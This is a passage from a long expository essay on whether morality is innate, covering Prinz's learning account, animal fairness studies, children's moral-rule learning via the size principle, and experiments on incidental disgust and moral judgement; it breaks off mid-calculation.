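The evidence for fixed stages comes mainly from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who described six stages of moral reasoning, from fear of punishment to universal principles. Prinz points out that people skip stages and move backwards. Most adults reliably reach only the fourth stage, and not until their late teens or twenties. People in village and tribal societies reason at the third stage, and education predicts how far someone gets. Moral reasoning therefore doesn't develop the way puberty or speech does. But Kohlberg never thought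 his stages were biologically programmed, so a nativist loses little by giving them up. The infant experiments would be stronger developmental evidence if other laboratories could reproduce them reliably.

Animals are a better source of evidence for nativists. In an experiment by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, capuchin monkeys readily exchanged tokens for cucumber until they saw another monkey get a grape for the same work. Many then refused the cucumber, which the researchers took as a sign of an early sense of fairness. But monkeys also refused it when the grapes were lying in a pile nearby. Brosnan and de Waal reply that monkeys facing the pile soon went back to accepting cucumber, whereas those watching another monkey get grapes refused more and more often. Prinz suggests that another monkey eating grapes is harder to ignore than a pile of them. The monkey offered cucumber may refuse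 it only because she wants a grape.

He has a similar explanation for an experiment with tamarins, small South American monkeys. A tamarin returned the favour when its partner pulled a bar that fed only the tamarin, but rarely did so when the pull fed them both. Marc Hauser and colleagues concluded that tamarins distinguish generosity from selfishness. Prinz thinks that when the pull fed both, the tamarin could see that its partner would pull the bar anyway, so it had nothing to gain from repaying it.

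Prinz would be more impressed by an ape that felt guilty about not sharing, or was outraged when one unrelated ape cheated another. This high standard comes from his definition of a moral sentiment, which requires both self-blame and blame of others. An ape that gets angry when a companion refuses to share with it may have part of what humans have. Prinz accepts that the ape's reaction and the human one may depend on related mechanisms, but he thinks it is misleading to call the ape's reaction "proto-moral". He admits this is partly a quibble over words.

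### Four ingredients and a rule against theft

Prinz lists four capacities that could together produce morality: non-moral emotions, emotions about emotions, the ability to take another person's perspective, and social preferences that aren't moral to begin with. He doesn't trace a single rule from start to finish, but a rule against stealing could develop like this.

Nina, who is four, takes a bracelet from her friend Rosa. Nina's mother shouts at her and is cold to her for the rest of the afternoon. Nina is frightened and sad, and the next time she thinks of taking something, she feels bad. The punishment has linked emotions she already had with a new kind of act. She also likes Rosa and is used to trading toys with her, so it bothers her that Rosa no longer wants to play.

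So far Nina has only learned something about her own behaviour. Prinz says a monkey can learn as much and still be indifferent when one monkey steals from another. But when Nina sees a boy take a doll from a girl she hardly knows, she imagines losing the doll herself and gets angry on the girl's behalf. The boy laughs, and Nina and the adults get angrier with him because he isn't sorry. Later, she takes a coin from her brother, notices that she doesn't feel sorry either, and feels bad about that.

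Nina is now disposed to blame herself and others for theft, even when she has nothing at stake. By Prinz's definition, she has a moral sentiment against stealing, although none of the capacities it is built from evolved to prevent theft.

Adults have good reason to go to this effort, Prinz argues, because intelligence makes people dangerous to one another. People can see that stealing pays and work out how to get away with it, and a society whose members acted on this would soon be in trouble. All societies therefore face the same problem, and they have the same psychological capacities for solving it, which would explain why they all have moral rules even though the rules differ.

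Prinz calls these suggestions sketchy and speculative. The hardest step to explain is how Nina gets from feeling bad to feeling guilty. A child who burns her hand on a stove becomes afraid of it, but she doesn't feel guilty if she touches it again. Punishment might likewise teach Nina only to fear getting caught. In *Morality and the pro-social emotions*, the philosopher Rosas quotes a fuller account from Prinz's 2007 book, in which guilt is sadness that has become attached to harming people we care about. This account better explains the role of Nina's mother's coldness, which would make a child sad about the damaged relationship as well as afraid. It doesn't explain as clearly why someone would feel guilty about stealing from a stranger who will never notice.

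Guilt is the ingredient most likely to have evolved for a moral purpose. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions a common speculation that our ancestors' outrage at cheats and bullies favoured people who felt guilty, since they were less likely to provoke it. If that is right, self-blame has a dedicated mechanism and Prinz's account fails at an important point. Prinz could reply that guilt evolved to repair close relationships, which would fit Haidt's observation that people feel it most after harming someone close to them. Both explanations are plausible but hard to test.

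### Whether the definition decides the outcome

The same volume includes a chapter by the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who argues that some moral themes are innate. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he and Prinz nonetheless agree about most of the facts. Both think that incest taboos grow out of an aversion to incest. Sripada calls the taboo innate because the aversion is likely to produce one in any culture, but Prinz says it isn't innate, since the aversion didn't evolve as a moral rule. Likewise, if people get angry on a victim's behalf because they are good at imagining themselves in her place, that anger is innate in Sripada's sense but not in Prinz's.

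Prinz's conclusion depends partly on his definition of "innate". If the word meant "develops reliably across environments" rather than "produced by a dedicated mechanism", he would have to call the existence of morality innate, since he thinks it is nearly inevitable in human societies. But evidence could still count against him under his own definition. Examples would be a moral ability that injury could destroy while leaving other social abilities intact, or a moral lesson that children learned much more easily than an equally unpleasant non-moral one.

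Prinz also concedes that people have innate emotions, are distressed by others' suffering, tend to care about one another and are predisposed to reciprocate. Many people who call morality innate may mean little more than this. But he denies that any of it amounts to believing that an act is wrong. A person who shares her lunch with a friend because she likes him is being kind, but she needn't think that she ought to share.

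The reviewer thinks Prinz has neglected a way in which learned traits can become innate. If learning a trait is useful in every generation, natural selection can favour individuals who need less and less experience to acquire it. Biologists call this genetic assimilation. Hostility to brutality and betrayal would have been useful to our ancestors for a very long time, so we might expect it to have become innate. Prinz could answer that there was little selection pressure for this, because parents were already teaching it reliably and with little effort. That answer is less convincing for children whose parents died or neglected them, who were presumably common. Still, although the argument gives us a reason to expect innate moral attitudes, it isn't evidence that we have them.

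### Rosas on inner conflict

Rosas accepts Prinz's distinction between behaving well and judging that one ought to, but thinks it fits nativism. He starts from a conflict he believes humans inherited, between wanting to get ahead at others' expense and caring about others. Moral emotions such as guilt help to settle this conflict by making people feel bad when they act selfishly. The outcome matters to everyone else in the group, so people negotiate in public about when somebody may put himself first. The rules differ because people negotiate them in different places and circumstances.

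He uses sexual fidelity as an example. Natural selection can favour faithful feelings in a species whose young need two parents, and also favour straying when the opportunity arises. Many birds form lasting pairs but also mate with others. As far as anyone knows, only humans argue about what counts as cheating, and in some societies certain affairs outside marriage don't count.

Rosas also finds a contradiction in Prinz's 2007 book. Prinz says there that innate good will is too vague to guide behaviour until culture adds specific rules, but also that people in very small societies might get by on "natural niceness" without moral rules. If niceness is enough in a small band, it can't be too vague to act on. Rosas credits Richard Joyce with a related objection, that the remark about natural niceness contradicts Prinz's claim elsewhere that all human societies need rules. Prinz doesn't depend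 on the claim about vagueness in his 2008 chapter. He says there that rules are necessary because clever people can gain from breaking them, which is quite close to Rosas's view that rules restrain selfishness.

Prinz and Rosas disagree mainly about where the abilities behind the rules came from. Prinz thinks that mind-reading (working out what others think and want) and rule-following already existed when people began to use them for morality. Rosas asks what else they could have evolved for. Mind-reading could have evolved for many other uses, such as hunting together, teaching a child to make a spear or guessing where a rival is going. Rosas considers one alternative, manipulating others, but thinks manipulation evolved under much the same pressures as morality. His more cautious claim is that mind-reading and public rules shaped each other's evolution. If so, Prinz's definition gives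 no clear answer, because it contrasts mechanisms that evolved for morality with mechanisms that evolved for something else, and these would have evolved for both.

### A mechanism for learning norms

Rule-following is the more serious problem for Prinz. Children everywhere pick up the norms of the people around them, even those with no obvious point, and tend to object when others break them. If this depends on a mechanism that evolved for learning norms, norm learning would fit the starling model.

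Whether that would make morality innate depends on what the mechanism evolved to do. If it spread because groups with shared rules about violence and food did better, morality is its main function and table manners are a by-product. If it evolved so that children could copy everything their group did, from making fires to greeting guests, moral rules are only some of the things children learn through it. Prinz could accept this second possibility without changing much of his account. He would have to add norm learning to his list of ingredients, and he would still need the blaming emotions to explain how moral norms differ from other norms.

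Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, partly accept the objections that Prinz and others have raised. They find little evidence for a universal moral grammar with a limited set of options, which is roughly the wrasse model. But they think children learn moral rules so easily that the human brain must be somehow prepared to learn them.

Ease of learning is the right sort of evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Nina might learn the rule against hitting faster than the rule about which fork to use because her brain is prepared for moral rules. Or she might learn it faster because hitting makes people scream, which already upsets her, and because her parents shout when she hits someone but only sigh when she uses the wrong fork. Only a matched comparison, like the one between the slug and the screech, could distinguish these explanations.

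Prinz thinks the answer matters in practice because, if people construct morality, they can treat it as a tool and improve it. In *The nativism debate and moral philosophy* (2008), her commentary on his chapter, Valerie Tiberius discusses relativism and whether nativism matters to philosophers' questions about moral motivation and knowledge. Prinz's practical conclusion needs more support, because learned traits can be hard to change and innate ones can be easy to work around. Most adults keep the accent they learned as children, for example, and glasses correct short sight even when it is inherited.

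Susan Dwyer, the other commentator on Prinz's chapter, defends nativism. In 1999 she had offered a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, the kind Prinz says nativists should be looking for. It tries to show that children know more about moral rules than their experience could have taught them. Prinz thinks their experience is enough to teach them what they know.

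## How children could learn moral rules

### The comparison with grammar

Dwyer's argument follows a famous one about language. English-speaking children learn to turn "the dog is hungry" into "is the dog hungry?" From examples like this, a child could conclude that you make a question by moving the first "is" to the front. But that rule would turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children make plenty of grammatical mistakes but hardly ever this one, even though they seldom hear the longer questions that would show the rule is wrong. Noam Chomsky concluded that children never seriously consider the simple rule, because they are born expecting grammar to depend on phrases and not just on word order.

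As Prinz sets it out, a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument starts from the premise that children of a certain age know a rule but haven't had enough evidence to pick it out from the alternatives by general-purpose learning. The conclusion is that some inborn capacity specific to that subject must have narrowed the alternatives. The claim about evidence is the hardest part to establish, because it requires knowing both what children hear and how much a general-purpose learner could learn from it. Linguists still dispute it even for grammar. In 2011, Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier argued that an ideal statistical learner could discover from ordinary speech to children that grammar depends on phrases.

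Mikhail applies the argument to judgements about killing. Theresa Lopez (2018) describes his evidence in *Learning Moral Rules*. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people to a side track where it will kill one. Most also think he may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this too would kill one person and save five. These answers fit the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as worse when it is a means to a good outcome than when it is a side effect. To judge this way, people must keep track of ends, means and side effects, and recognise acts such as battery as wrong on the face of it. Mikhail finds it implausible that people acquire this ability through instruction or learning, so he proposes an innate moral faculty.

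Adults have had decades to learn moral distinctions, so the argument for innateness is stronger if young children make similar ones. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir favour learning, but in *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023) they accept that young children do. They cite evidence that three-year-olds already have a subtle understanding of rules, so the dispute is about how children acquire it.

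### Hitting and wearing pyjamas

Dwyer's example is the moral/conventional distinction. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues test for it by telling a child about one pupil who hits another and one who comes to school in pyjamas. They ask how bad each act is, why it is wrong, and whether it would be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it. Children typically answer that hitting is worse, that it is wrong because it hurts, and that it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, whereas wearing pyjamas would then be fine. Turiel and Judith Smetana have surveyed evidence of this pattern across cultures, social classes, religions and ages.

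Dwyer points out that children begin to show the distinction between the ages of two and three. Parents punish both kinds of breach and don't explain the difference. Parenting styles vary a great deal, yet children all over the world seem to end up with the same understanding. She concludes that the capacity behind it is innate.

Prinz, drawing on work by Daniel Kelly and Stephen Stich, doubts that Turiel's three questions pick out morality. Eating the last biscuit without offering to share is morally wrong but trivial, while going to work naked breaks a mere convention but is serious. Many people think ritual scarring is harmful but morally acceptable. Some Jews regard their dietary laws as binding only because God commanded them, and only on Jews, but don't see them as etiquette. Kelly, Stich and colleagues also asked adults about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Nearly everybody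 condemned the whipping in a story set today, but about half accepted an equally painful whipping in a story set 300 years ago, when the practice was normal.

He suggests that most rules have a moral part and a conventional part. Wearing shoes indoors in Japan breaks a convention, but it is also disrespectful, and people consider disrespect a moral matter. In his view, the moral part is whatever people enforce by blaming themselves and others.

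If the three features don't always occur together, children may have less to know than Dwyer supposes. They could learn separately that some acts make adults furious, that some make other children cry, and that a teacher can cancel some rules but not others. But the features occur together in the standard examples, and young children seem to notice this, so an explanation is still needed despite the critics' objections.

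### How parents respond to each

Prinz accepts Turiel's distinction for the sake of argument and replies that children have plenty of evidence for it. According to studies he cites, parents tend to respond to moral breaches by asserting their power and talking about rights, and to breaches of convention by reasoning and appealing to social order. Researchers have observed this difference among parents of three-year-olds, and in Japan and India. At a party with four 18-month-olds, Prinz himself saw that when one child hurt another, the parents scolded the offender angrily, sent him to a corner or made him say sorry, but they never got angry about manners. Children also learn the difference from other children, who may laugh at a boy who comes to school in pyjamas but will be furious with one who starts fights.

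One weakness of this reply is the children's ages. The children Dwyer describes are between two and three, but the studies start at three, and Prinz can only presume that parents behave the same way with younger children. A single party is also weak evidence. Still, Dwyer's argument requires that children have poor evidence to learn from. A toddler who bites someone hears the victim scream as well as being scolded, which doesn't happen when she eats with her fingers.

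Prinz anticipates a better objection, that a child can learn from experience that bullying is wrong but not that axe murder or embezzlement is, because she has never tried them. He answers that adults tell children not to harm others and that children can apply this rule to new cases. But Partington and colleagues cite an analysis of conversations between parents and young children in which explicit moral instruction was rare and usually amounted to "no!" or "don't!", so many toddlers may never hear the rule. They might not need it for axe murder, which hurts someone, as a shove does. Embezzlement is harder to recognize as wrong without the rule, because nobody cries and the victim may not find out for years.

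Prinz predicts that children will be bad at guessing adult values when new cases don't resemble familiar ones, as with rules about rank or sex. He knows of no case in which children generalise correctly without enough instruction, and he invites nativists to find one.

Another way to look for moral knowledge without moral teaching would be to study a child nobody had raised. In 1799, a boy of about twelve came out of a forest in southern France, apparently after years alone. A young physician, Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, took him in and named him Victor. Once, after Victor had worked well for two hours, Itard pretended to be angry, threw the boy's books around the room and dragged him towards the closet he had used for punishment. Victor had always submitted when he had done something wrong, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard was delighted and took the bite as proof of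 a sense of justice. But Itard had by then spent a long time punishing Victor for stealing, so the boy had already been taught some rules. Prinz also points out that even rats can react violently when they are punished instead of getting a reward they expect.

### Learning by feeling bad

Prinz thinks moral education works mainly by emotional conditioning, in which a child learns to feel bad about an act because bad experiences have followed it. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a standard mathematical model of conditioning in 1972, and a simplified version shows how this could work for Nina, the four-year-old who took her friend's bracelet.

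Let V be how bad Nina feels at the thought of taking something, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as bad as a scolding can make her feel). Let a be her learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. After each scolding, V becomes

V + a(1 − V)

If a is 0.3 and Nina starts with no bad feeling, the first scolding raises it to 0.30. The second adds 0.3 × 0.70, raising it to 0.51, and the third adds 0.3 × 0.49, raising it to about 0.66. Each scolding adds less than the one before because Nina expects it more. The value 0.3 is only illustrative, and a more fearful child might have a higher one.

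The bad feeling can also weaken in this model. If Nina takes something and nothing bad happens, V falls by 30%, from 0.66 to 0.46, and after a second such theft to 0.32. So a child who kept getting away with theft should gradually stop feeling bad about it. Most people don't lose the feeling, perhaps because it stops them from stealing, so they never find out that they could get away with it.

Conditioning requires a signal that already feels bad, such as shouting, coldness from a parent or another child's crying. These signals needn't be moral, so the mechanism fits Prinz's view. Conditioning also requires Nina to see that taking a bracelet and taking a coin are the same kind of act, and the equation doesn't explain how she does.

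Shaun Nichols, a philosopher who once gave emotion a larger role in his account of morality, thinks this kind of learning explains too little. The philosopher Joshua May summarises his argument in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023). Parents can simply tell children to respect their elders, so people don't learn this rule the way a rat learns to avoid an electrified corner of its cage. May agrees but thinks both kinds of learning matter. Parents tell children not to lie but rarely list the exceptions, so a child may learn that white lies are acceptable by noticing that nobody punishes them and that being told one hardly hurts.

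Feeling bad about something is also different from having a moral rule against it. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, gives the example of rain that spoils a picnic. We feel bad about the rain, but we don't want to punish it, and we don't mind if somebody else enjoys it. Prinz could reply that moral conditioning produces guilt and anger, and that nobody feels guilty about rain. But this explains only what makes Nina's attitude to stealing a moral one, and she still has to work out how far the rule extends.

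### Working out how far a rule extends

Children face the same problem with words. Lopez describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word applied to one Dalmatian and took it to mean dogs in general. When they heard it applied to three Dalmatians, they took it to mean only Dalmatians, even though nobody had told them that it didn't apply to poodles. If the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to have spots.

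According to the size principle in statistics, when several hypotheses fit the evidence, each example gives more support to those that allow fewer possibilities. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that people also use this principle to learn moral rules.

Suppose Nina sees adults scold three children, one for taking a toy, one for taking a sweet and one for taking a hat, and considers two rules that might explain it. The narrow rule forbids four kinds of act: taking someone's toys, food, clothes or money. The wide rule also forbids standing by while somebody else takes any of these, for a total of eight. Assume that each act a rule forbids is equally likely to come up. Under the narrow rule, each example then has a probability of 1/4, so all three together have a probability of (1/4)³, or 1/64. Under the wide rule, the probability is (1/8)³,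 or 1/512. The evidence is therefore eight times as probable under the narrow rule. If Nina began by thinking the two rules equally likely, the probability of the narrow rule is now 8/9, or about 89%.

In this way, a child could learn that she mustn't steal but needn't stop other people from stealing, without anyone telling her so. The calculation assumes that the scoldings are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. If adults only notice the child holding the sweet, and never the one who stood by, Nina can learn very little from the absence of scoldings for standing by.

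Nichols, in *Rational rules* (2021), extends this kind of explanation to several other features of morality. May explains how it might account for the doctrine of double effect. The harms people intend are a subset of those they foresee, so a child who hears adults condemn only intended harms should infer a rule against those alone. Nichols also has an explanation for why hitting seems wrong everywhere and wearing pyjamas only in some places. A child in Australia may assume that July is winter for everyone until she sees films in which it is summer. She may likewise decide that a rule holds only in some places if people disagree about it, and everywhere if they all agree. Whether people agree would thus give children some evidence for Turiel's distinction, even if their parents punished every breach alike.

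May points out that many everyday wrongs don't fit a narrow rule. People leave debts unpaid, leave dishes unwashed and forget birthdays, and most of these wrongs are failures to act. Children can learn wide rules if adults criticise them for such failures, but a complete theory would need evidence that adults do this often enough.

### Ribbons on an island

The experiments use invented rules so that nobody knows the answer in advance. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants in the 2016 research saw a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, and inferred that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it. The size principle can't produce much confidence from one example. In Nina's case, a single scolding would make the narrow rule only twice as likely as the wide one. People must therefore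 have started with a preference for rules about actions. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this preference because most of the rules they have met are of this kind, though a nativist could say that it is inborn.

Partington and colleagues tested whether people use the size principle to decide whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island inhabited by about 100 cartoon creatures, usually of two kinds, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each kind wore ribbons. A video then identified four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as breaking a rule. Four violators in a row from a small minority would be very unlikely unless the rule applied only to that group, whereas four from a large majority are very weak evidence that it does.

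The table shows how often people applied the rule to someone outside the violators' group. It compares them with a model learner that starts with no preference between a rule for one group and a rule for everybody. The researchers tested 120 children aged five to eight, but with only two of the group sizes.

| Violators' group as a share of the island | Model learner | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
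| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | Not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | Not tested |

Adults shifted in the direction the size principle predicts, and so did seven- and eight-year-olds, who limited the rule to the violators' group in 33% of usable trials when the group was small and 18% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everybody in both cases, although they showed some sensitivity to the numbers when they described it themselves.

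Partington and colleagues conclude that people learn rationally but start with a preference for rules that cover everyone. The figures don't quite fit this. When all the islanders belong to one group, the violations can't favour either rule, so the adults' 70% should reflect their starting preference. An ideal learner with that preference would match the adults well when the group made up 80% of the island. But when it made up 20%, the ideal learner would apply the rule to outsiders less than 1% of the time, while the adults did so 28% of the time, so the adults drew much less from the evidence. Some may have ignored the numbers altogether while others used them properly, which an average would hide.

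### Whether people learn like this

Fu agrees with Nichols that people learn moral rules through general abilities but denies that they are Bayesian learners. One of her weaker objections relies on a well-known problem about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Most people say that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This shows that people can be bad at answering explicit questions about probability, but not that they fail to use the size principle, which concerns how far examples support a hypothesis. Young children seem to use this principle when they learn words.

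Fu also argues that people defend beliefs they identify with and often hold them more strongly after hearing evidence against them. If moral beliefs are like this, that is a serious problem for a theory of how adults revise them, but less of one for an account of how a toddler learns her first rules, since she has no moral convictions to protect.

Her objection that a rule about ribbons isn't moral is stronger, because the ribbon experiments can't rule out that people learn moral rules differently. The children's ages are also a problem for Nichols. Five-year-olds showed little sensitivity to the statistics when they judged who was breaking the rule, and Dwyer's argument is about children under three. Three- and four-year-olds do use similar statistics to work out which toys somebody likes, so they may have the ability but not yet apply it to rules.

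Rule induction also requires children to understand a good deal already. Nina's calculation began with two candidate rules, and she could consider them only because she already understood taking, owning and standing by. To learn the doctrine of double effect, she would also need the concept of intention. Learning theorists can say that children acquire such concepts to understand behaviour in general. But a nativist can ask why children consider these rules and not the countless others that fit the same scoldings, such as a rule against taking things on weekdays. The size principle doesn't answer this question, which is much the same as the one Chomsky asked about grammar.

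### Wanting to do what others do

As Fu notes, working out a rule is also different from adopting it. An adult can discover that Glerks mustn't wear ribbons without feeling that she should take off her own ribbon. Theories of cultural learning are meant to explain why children follow the rules they discover and object when others break them.

In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2006), Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed an innate norm system with two parts. One part detects behaviour that suggests a norm, such as someone getting angry at a breach, then infers the norm and stores it. The other motivates people to follow stored norms as ends in themselves and to punish those who don't. The content of the norms comes entirely from the surrounding culture, so a child could store a rule about forks as easily as a rule about theft. In Prinz's terms, this is a starling model.

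Children seem to infer norms very readily. Partington and colleagues describe studies in which researchers told children that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones. Most children aged 3 to 12 then said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries, although nobody had mentioned a rule. The evolutionary theorists Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich explain this readiness by arguing that natural selection favoured people who could recognise common local behaviour and wanted to adopt it, because individuals did better when they coordinated with their group.

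In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people genetically inherit only general-purpose processes, such as learning from reward and punishment, which many other animals share. These processes can make a child conform without any idea of a rule. More sophisticated abilities, such as thinking about what a rule requires or explaining why somebody broke it, develop as children talk and interact with people who already have them. Heyes thinks these abilities are specialised for norms but that children acquire them through culture, as they do reading. People did not evolve to read, but those who learn to do it develop skills that work only on text.

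The two theories assume different motives. Sripada and Stich hold that people are born with a motive to comply with norms for their own sake, while Heyes holds that it is enough at first for children to like approval and dislike punishment. The evidence so far fits both theories because most of the children in these studies are at least three, and by then they have heard "we don't do that" thousands of times. Following children in communities where adults comment much less on what people should do would help researchers distinguish between the theories. If those children began to protest at breaches of norms at the usual age, that would favour an innate system, whereas a long delay would favour Heyes.

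## Whether felt disgust makes moral judgement harsher

Many psychologists think that adults rely largely on feeling when they apply moral rules to particular acts. If so, an unrelated bad smell in the room might make a theft seem worse. Researchers have tested this idea by using hypnosis, filthy desks and bitter drinks to induce disgust. Their early results were striking, but larger studies have mostly failed to reproduce them.

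### The social intuitionist model

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) discusses a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once while travelling together in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, feel closer afterwards and decide not to do it again. Haidt reports that most people who hear the story immediately say that it was wrong and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception, and then emotional damage, although the story makes clear that there was none. Many finally say that they can't explain it but just know it's wrong.

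Haidt concluded that moral judgements usually come from intuition, meaning that a verdict and a feeling of liking or disliking suddenly appear in a person's mind without her being aware of having weighed any evidence. Reasoning mostly comes later, when she uses it to defend the verdict rather than to look for the truth.

Haidt's social intuitionist model has six links. Suppose Anna hears about Julie and Mark, feels a flash of revulsion and judges that they did wrong (the intuitive judgement link). Her friend Ben asks why, so she searches for arguments (post hoc reasoning). Her arguments may trigger a new intuition in Ben (reasoned persuasion), or he may adopt her view just because she is his friend (social persuasion). Haidt thinks the other two links are less common. Anna might reason her way to a conclusion that overrides her first reaction (reasoned judgement), or imagine herself in Julie's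 place and have a second intuition that competes with the first (private reflection).

Haidt treats intuition and reasoning as two kinds of cognition, with intuition being fast and automatic and reasoning slow and deliberate. An intuition needn't be an emotion, but he includes moral emotions among the intuitions that he says directly cause judgements. One of his main examples is revulsion at incest.

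The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore had earlier proposed that feelings can affect judgements because people use them as information about whatever they are judging. If someone asks a man on a rainy afternoon how his life is going, he may answer gloomily because he mistakes a low mood caused by the rain for a sign that his life is going badly. Once he realises that the rain caused his mood, he should discount it. Similarly, a woman who feels queasy while reading about a bribe may take her queasiness as a sign that the bribe is especially bad.

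### Three claims about disgust

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, distinguish three claims that are easily confused. The *elicitation* claim is that people feel disgust because they have judged an act to be wrong. The *amplification* claim is that disgust makes a wrong act seem worse. The *moralization* claim is that disgust alone can make people condemn an act they would otherwise think harmless. The elicitation claim is compatible with a theory in which reasoning alone produces the judgement and disgust follows from it. The other two claims give disgust a causal role in judgement.

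People who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2022) combined 512 results from more than 72,000 people and found an average correlation of 0.23. But this doesn't show that disgust causes the harshness. Landy and Goodwin point out that we often come across dog mess because somebody failed to clean it up, so a person who is strict about other people's behaviour may notice it more and be disgusted more often. Political conservatism could also contribute to both disgust and harshness.

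Experiments avoid these problems by inducing incidental disgust in some people, meaning disgust whose cause is unrelated to the act they are judging. Disgust suits this purpose better than anger because people can be disgusted by a rotting carcass without thinking that anybody has done wrong, whereas anger usually involves that thought.

### The hypnosis study

Wheatley and Haidt published the first experiment of this kind in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (2005). They hypnotised 64 highly hypnotisable people and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, which was "take" for half of them and "often" for the rest. They also told them to forget this instruction. The participants then read six stories about wrongdoing, three of which contained their trigger word. In one story, for example, a congressman either "will take bribes" or "is often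 bribed". Participants marked how wrong each act was on a line, and the researchers converted the marks to scores from 0 to 100.

The analysis covered the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. On average, they rated acts at 73.9 when the story contained their trigger word and 64.7 when it didn't. The hypnosis seems to have worked, since when assistants invited everyone to "take" a cookie, people whose trigger word was "take" took about half as many as the others.

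The effect varied widely between stories. With the trigger word, ratings rose from 43 to 68 for sex between second cousins and from 79 to 91 for bribery, but stayed at about 65 for eating one's dead dog. Readers already found the dog story very disgusting without the trigger word, so extra disgust may have made little difference. May (2014), in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, notes that the difference was statistically significant in only two of the six stories. He also warns that people who are easy to hypnotise may be unusual in other ways.

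A second experiment, with 63 people in the analysis, produced a smaller difference (73.4 against 69.6), which was significant on one statistical test but not on another. The trigger word didn't make people more negative about unrelated things such as shopping malls, so it had not simply put them in a bad mood. Wheatley and Haidt also added a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. The average rating of how wrong his behaviour was rose from 2.7 without the trigger word to 14.0 with it, and one participant wrote that Dan seemed to be "up to something".

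This is the best-known evidence for moralisation, and several philosophers have written as if the hypnotised participants condemned Dan. May objects that a rating of 14 out of 100 is still close to "not at all morally wrong". According to an earlier version of the paper that he consulted, only two people rated Dan above 65. A few participants may have moralised Dan's behaviour, but the typical participant did not.

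Other researchers have since tried a similar design without hypnosis. Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment in which people learned to associate disgust with the word "part", then judged wrongs in stories with and without the word. The word made no difference to their judgements.

### A smell, a desk, a memory and a film

Simone Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Alexander Jordan then tried four sources of disgust that were more ordinary in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). "Embodied" means that bodily sensations such as nausea help to produce the judgement rather than merely accompany it.

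In the first experiment, participants judged four acts while some of them could smell a novelty "fart spray". They used a seven-point scale, with lower numbers meaning stronger condemnation. The average was 3.75 without the spray, 3.15 with a mild smell and 3.18 with a strong one. A drop of about 0.6 points is noticeable but modest, and the strong smell had no more effect than the mild one. People may have realised that the strong smell was affecting them and discounted it, but these averages don't show that they did. May adds that the mild smell had a significant effect on only two of the four stories, and the strong smell on only one, which was not one of those two.

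In the second experiment, some participants sat at a sticky desk with old food nearby. In the third, they wrote about a time when something physically disgusted them. In the fourth, they watched a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a filthy public toilet for his drugs. In all three, only people sensitive to their own bodily sensations judged more harshly. The researchers measured this sensitivity with a questionnaire that included statements such as "I am quick to sense the hunger contractions of my stomach."

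This pattern makes sense if people use their feelings as information, because people who hardly notice sensations in their stomachs have less to misread. However, May argues that an effect in one subgroup is not good evidence about people in general, and there is no independent evidence that the others were affected without showing it.

The fourth experiment also included a sad film, which did not have the same effect as disgust, so a bad mood alone seemed not to be enough. Later work suggests that the effect may not be specific to disgust. Landy and Goodwin cite one study in which several other arousing emotions also made judgements harsher. In another, the sound of someone vomiting affected only judgements about purity, while an irritating noise affected judgements about harm and fairness. In *Re-evaluating moral disgust*, Landy and Piazza (2019) link sensitivity to many feelings, including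 disgust, with extreme ratings in many kinds of moral and non-moral judgement.

Participants might also have felt disapproval as well as disgust. A student who has to work at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and a viewer of *Trainspotting* may disapprove of the addict. Either reaction could make participants judge the next thing they read more harshly. Landy and Goodwin think this problem affects nearly all such experiments, because researchers deliberately expose people to something nasty without warning them.

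The 2008 paper also mentions a pilot study in which people put their arms into a disgusting, gooey substance. Their moral judgements didn't change. Schnall and her co-authors suggested that people didn't connect their disgust with the stories because the goo was so obviously its source. That may be right, but the theory is hard to test if it can be made to fit any result, whether the disgust is weak or strong.

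### Clean thoughts and clean hands

If disgust makes people harsher, cleanliness might make them more lenient. Schnall, Benton and Harvey, in *With a Clean Conscience* (2008), asked 40 students to make sentences from sets of jumbled words. For half of the students, many of the sets included a word such as "pure" or "washed". The students then rated how wrong six acts were, including keeping the money from a lost wallet and lying on a résumé, on a scale from 0 to 9. Those who had seen the cleanliness words gave an average rating of 4.98, compared with 5.81 for the others.

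Psychologists often express such a difference as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary. Here the difference is 0.83 and the standard deviation about 1.37, so

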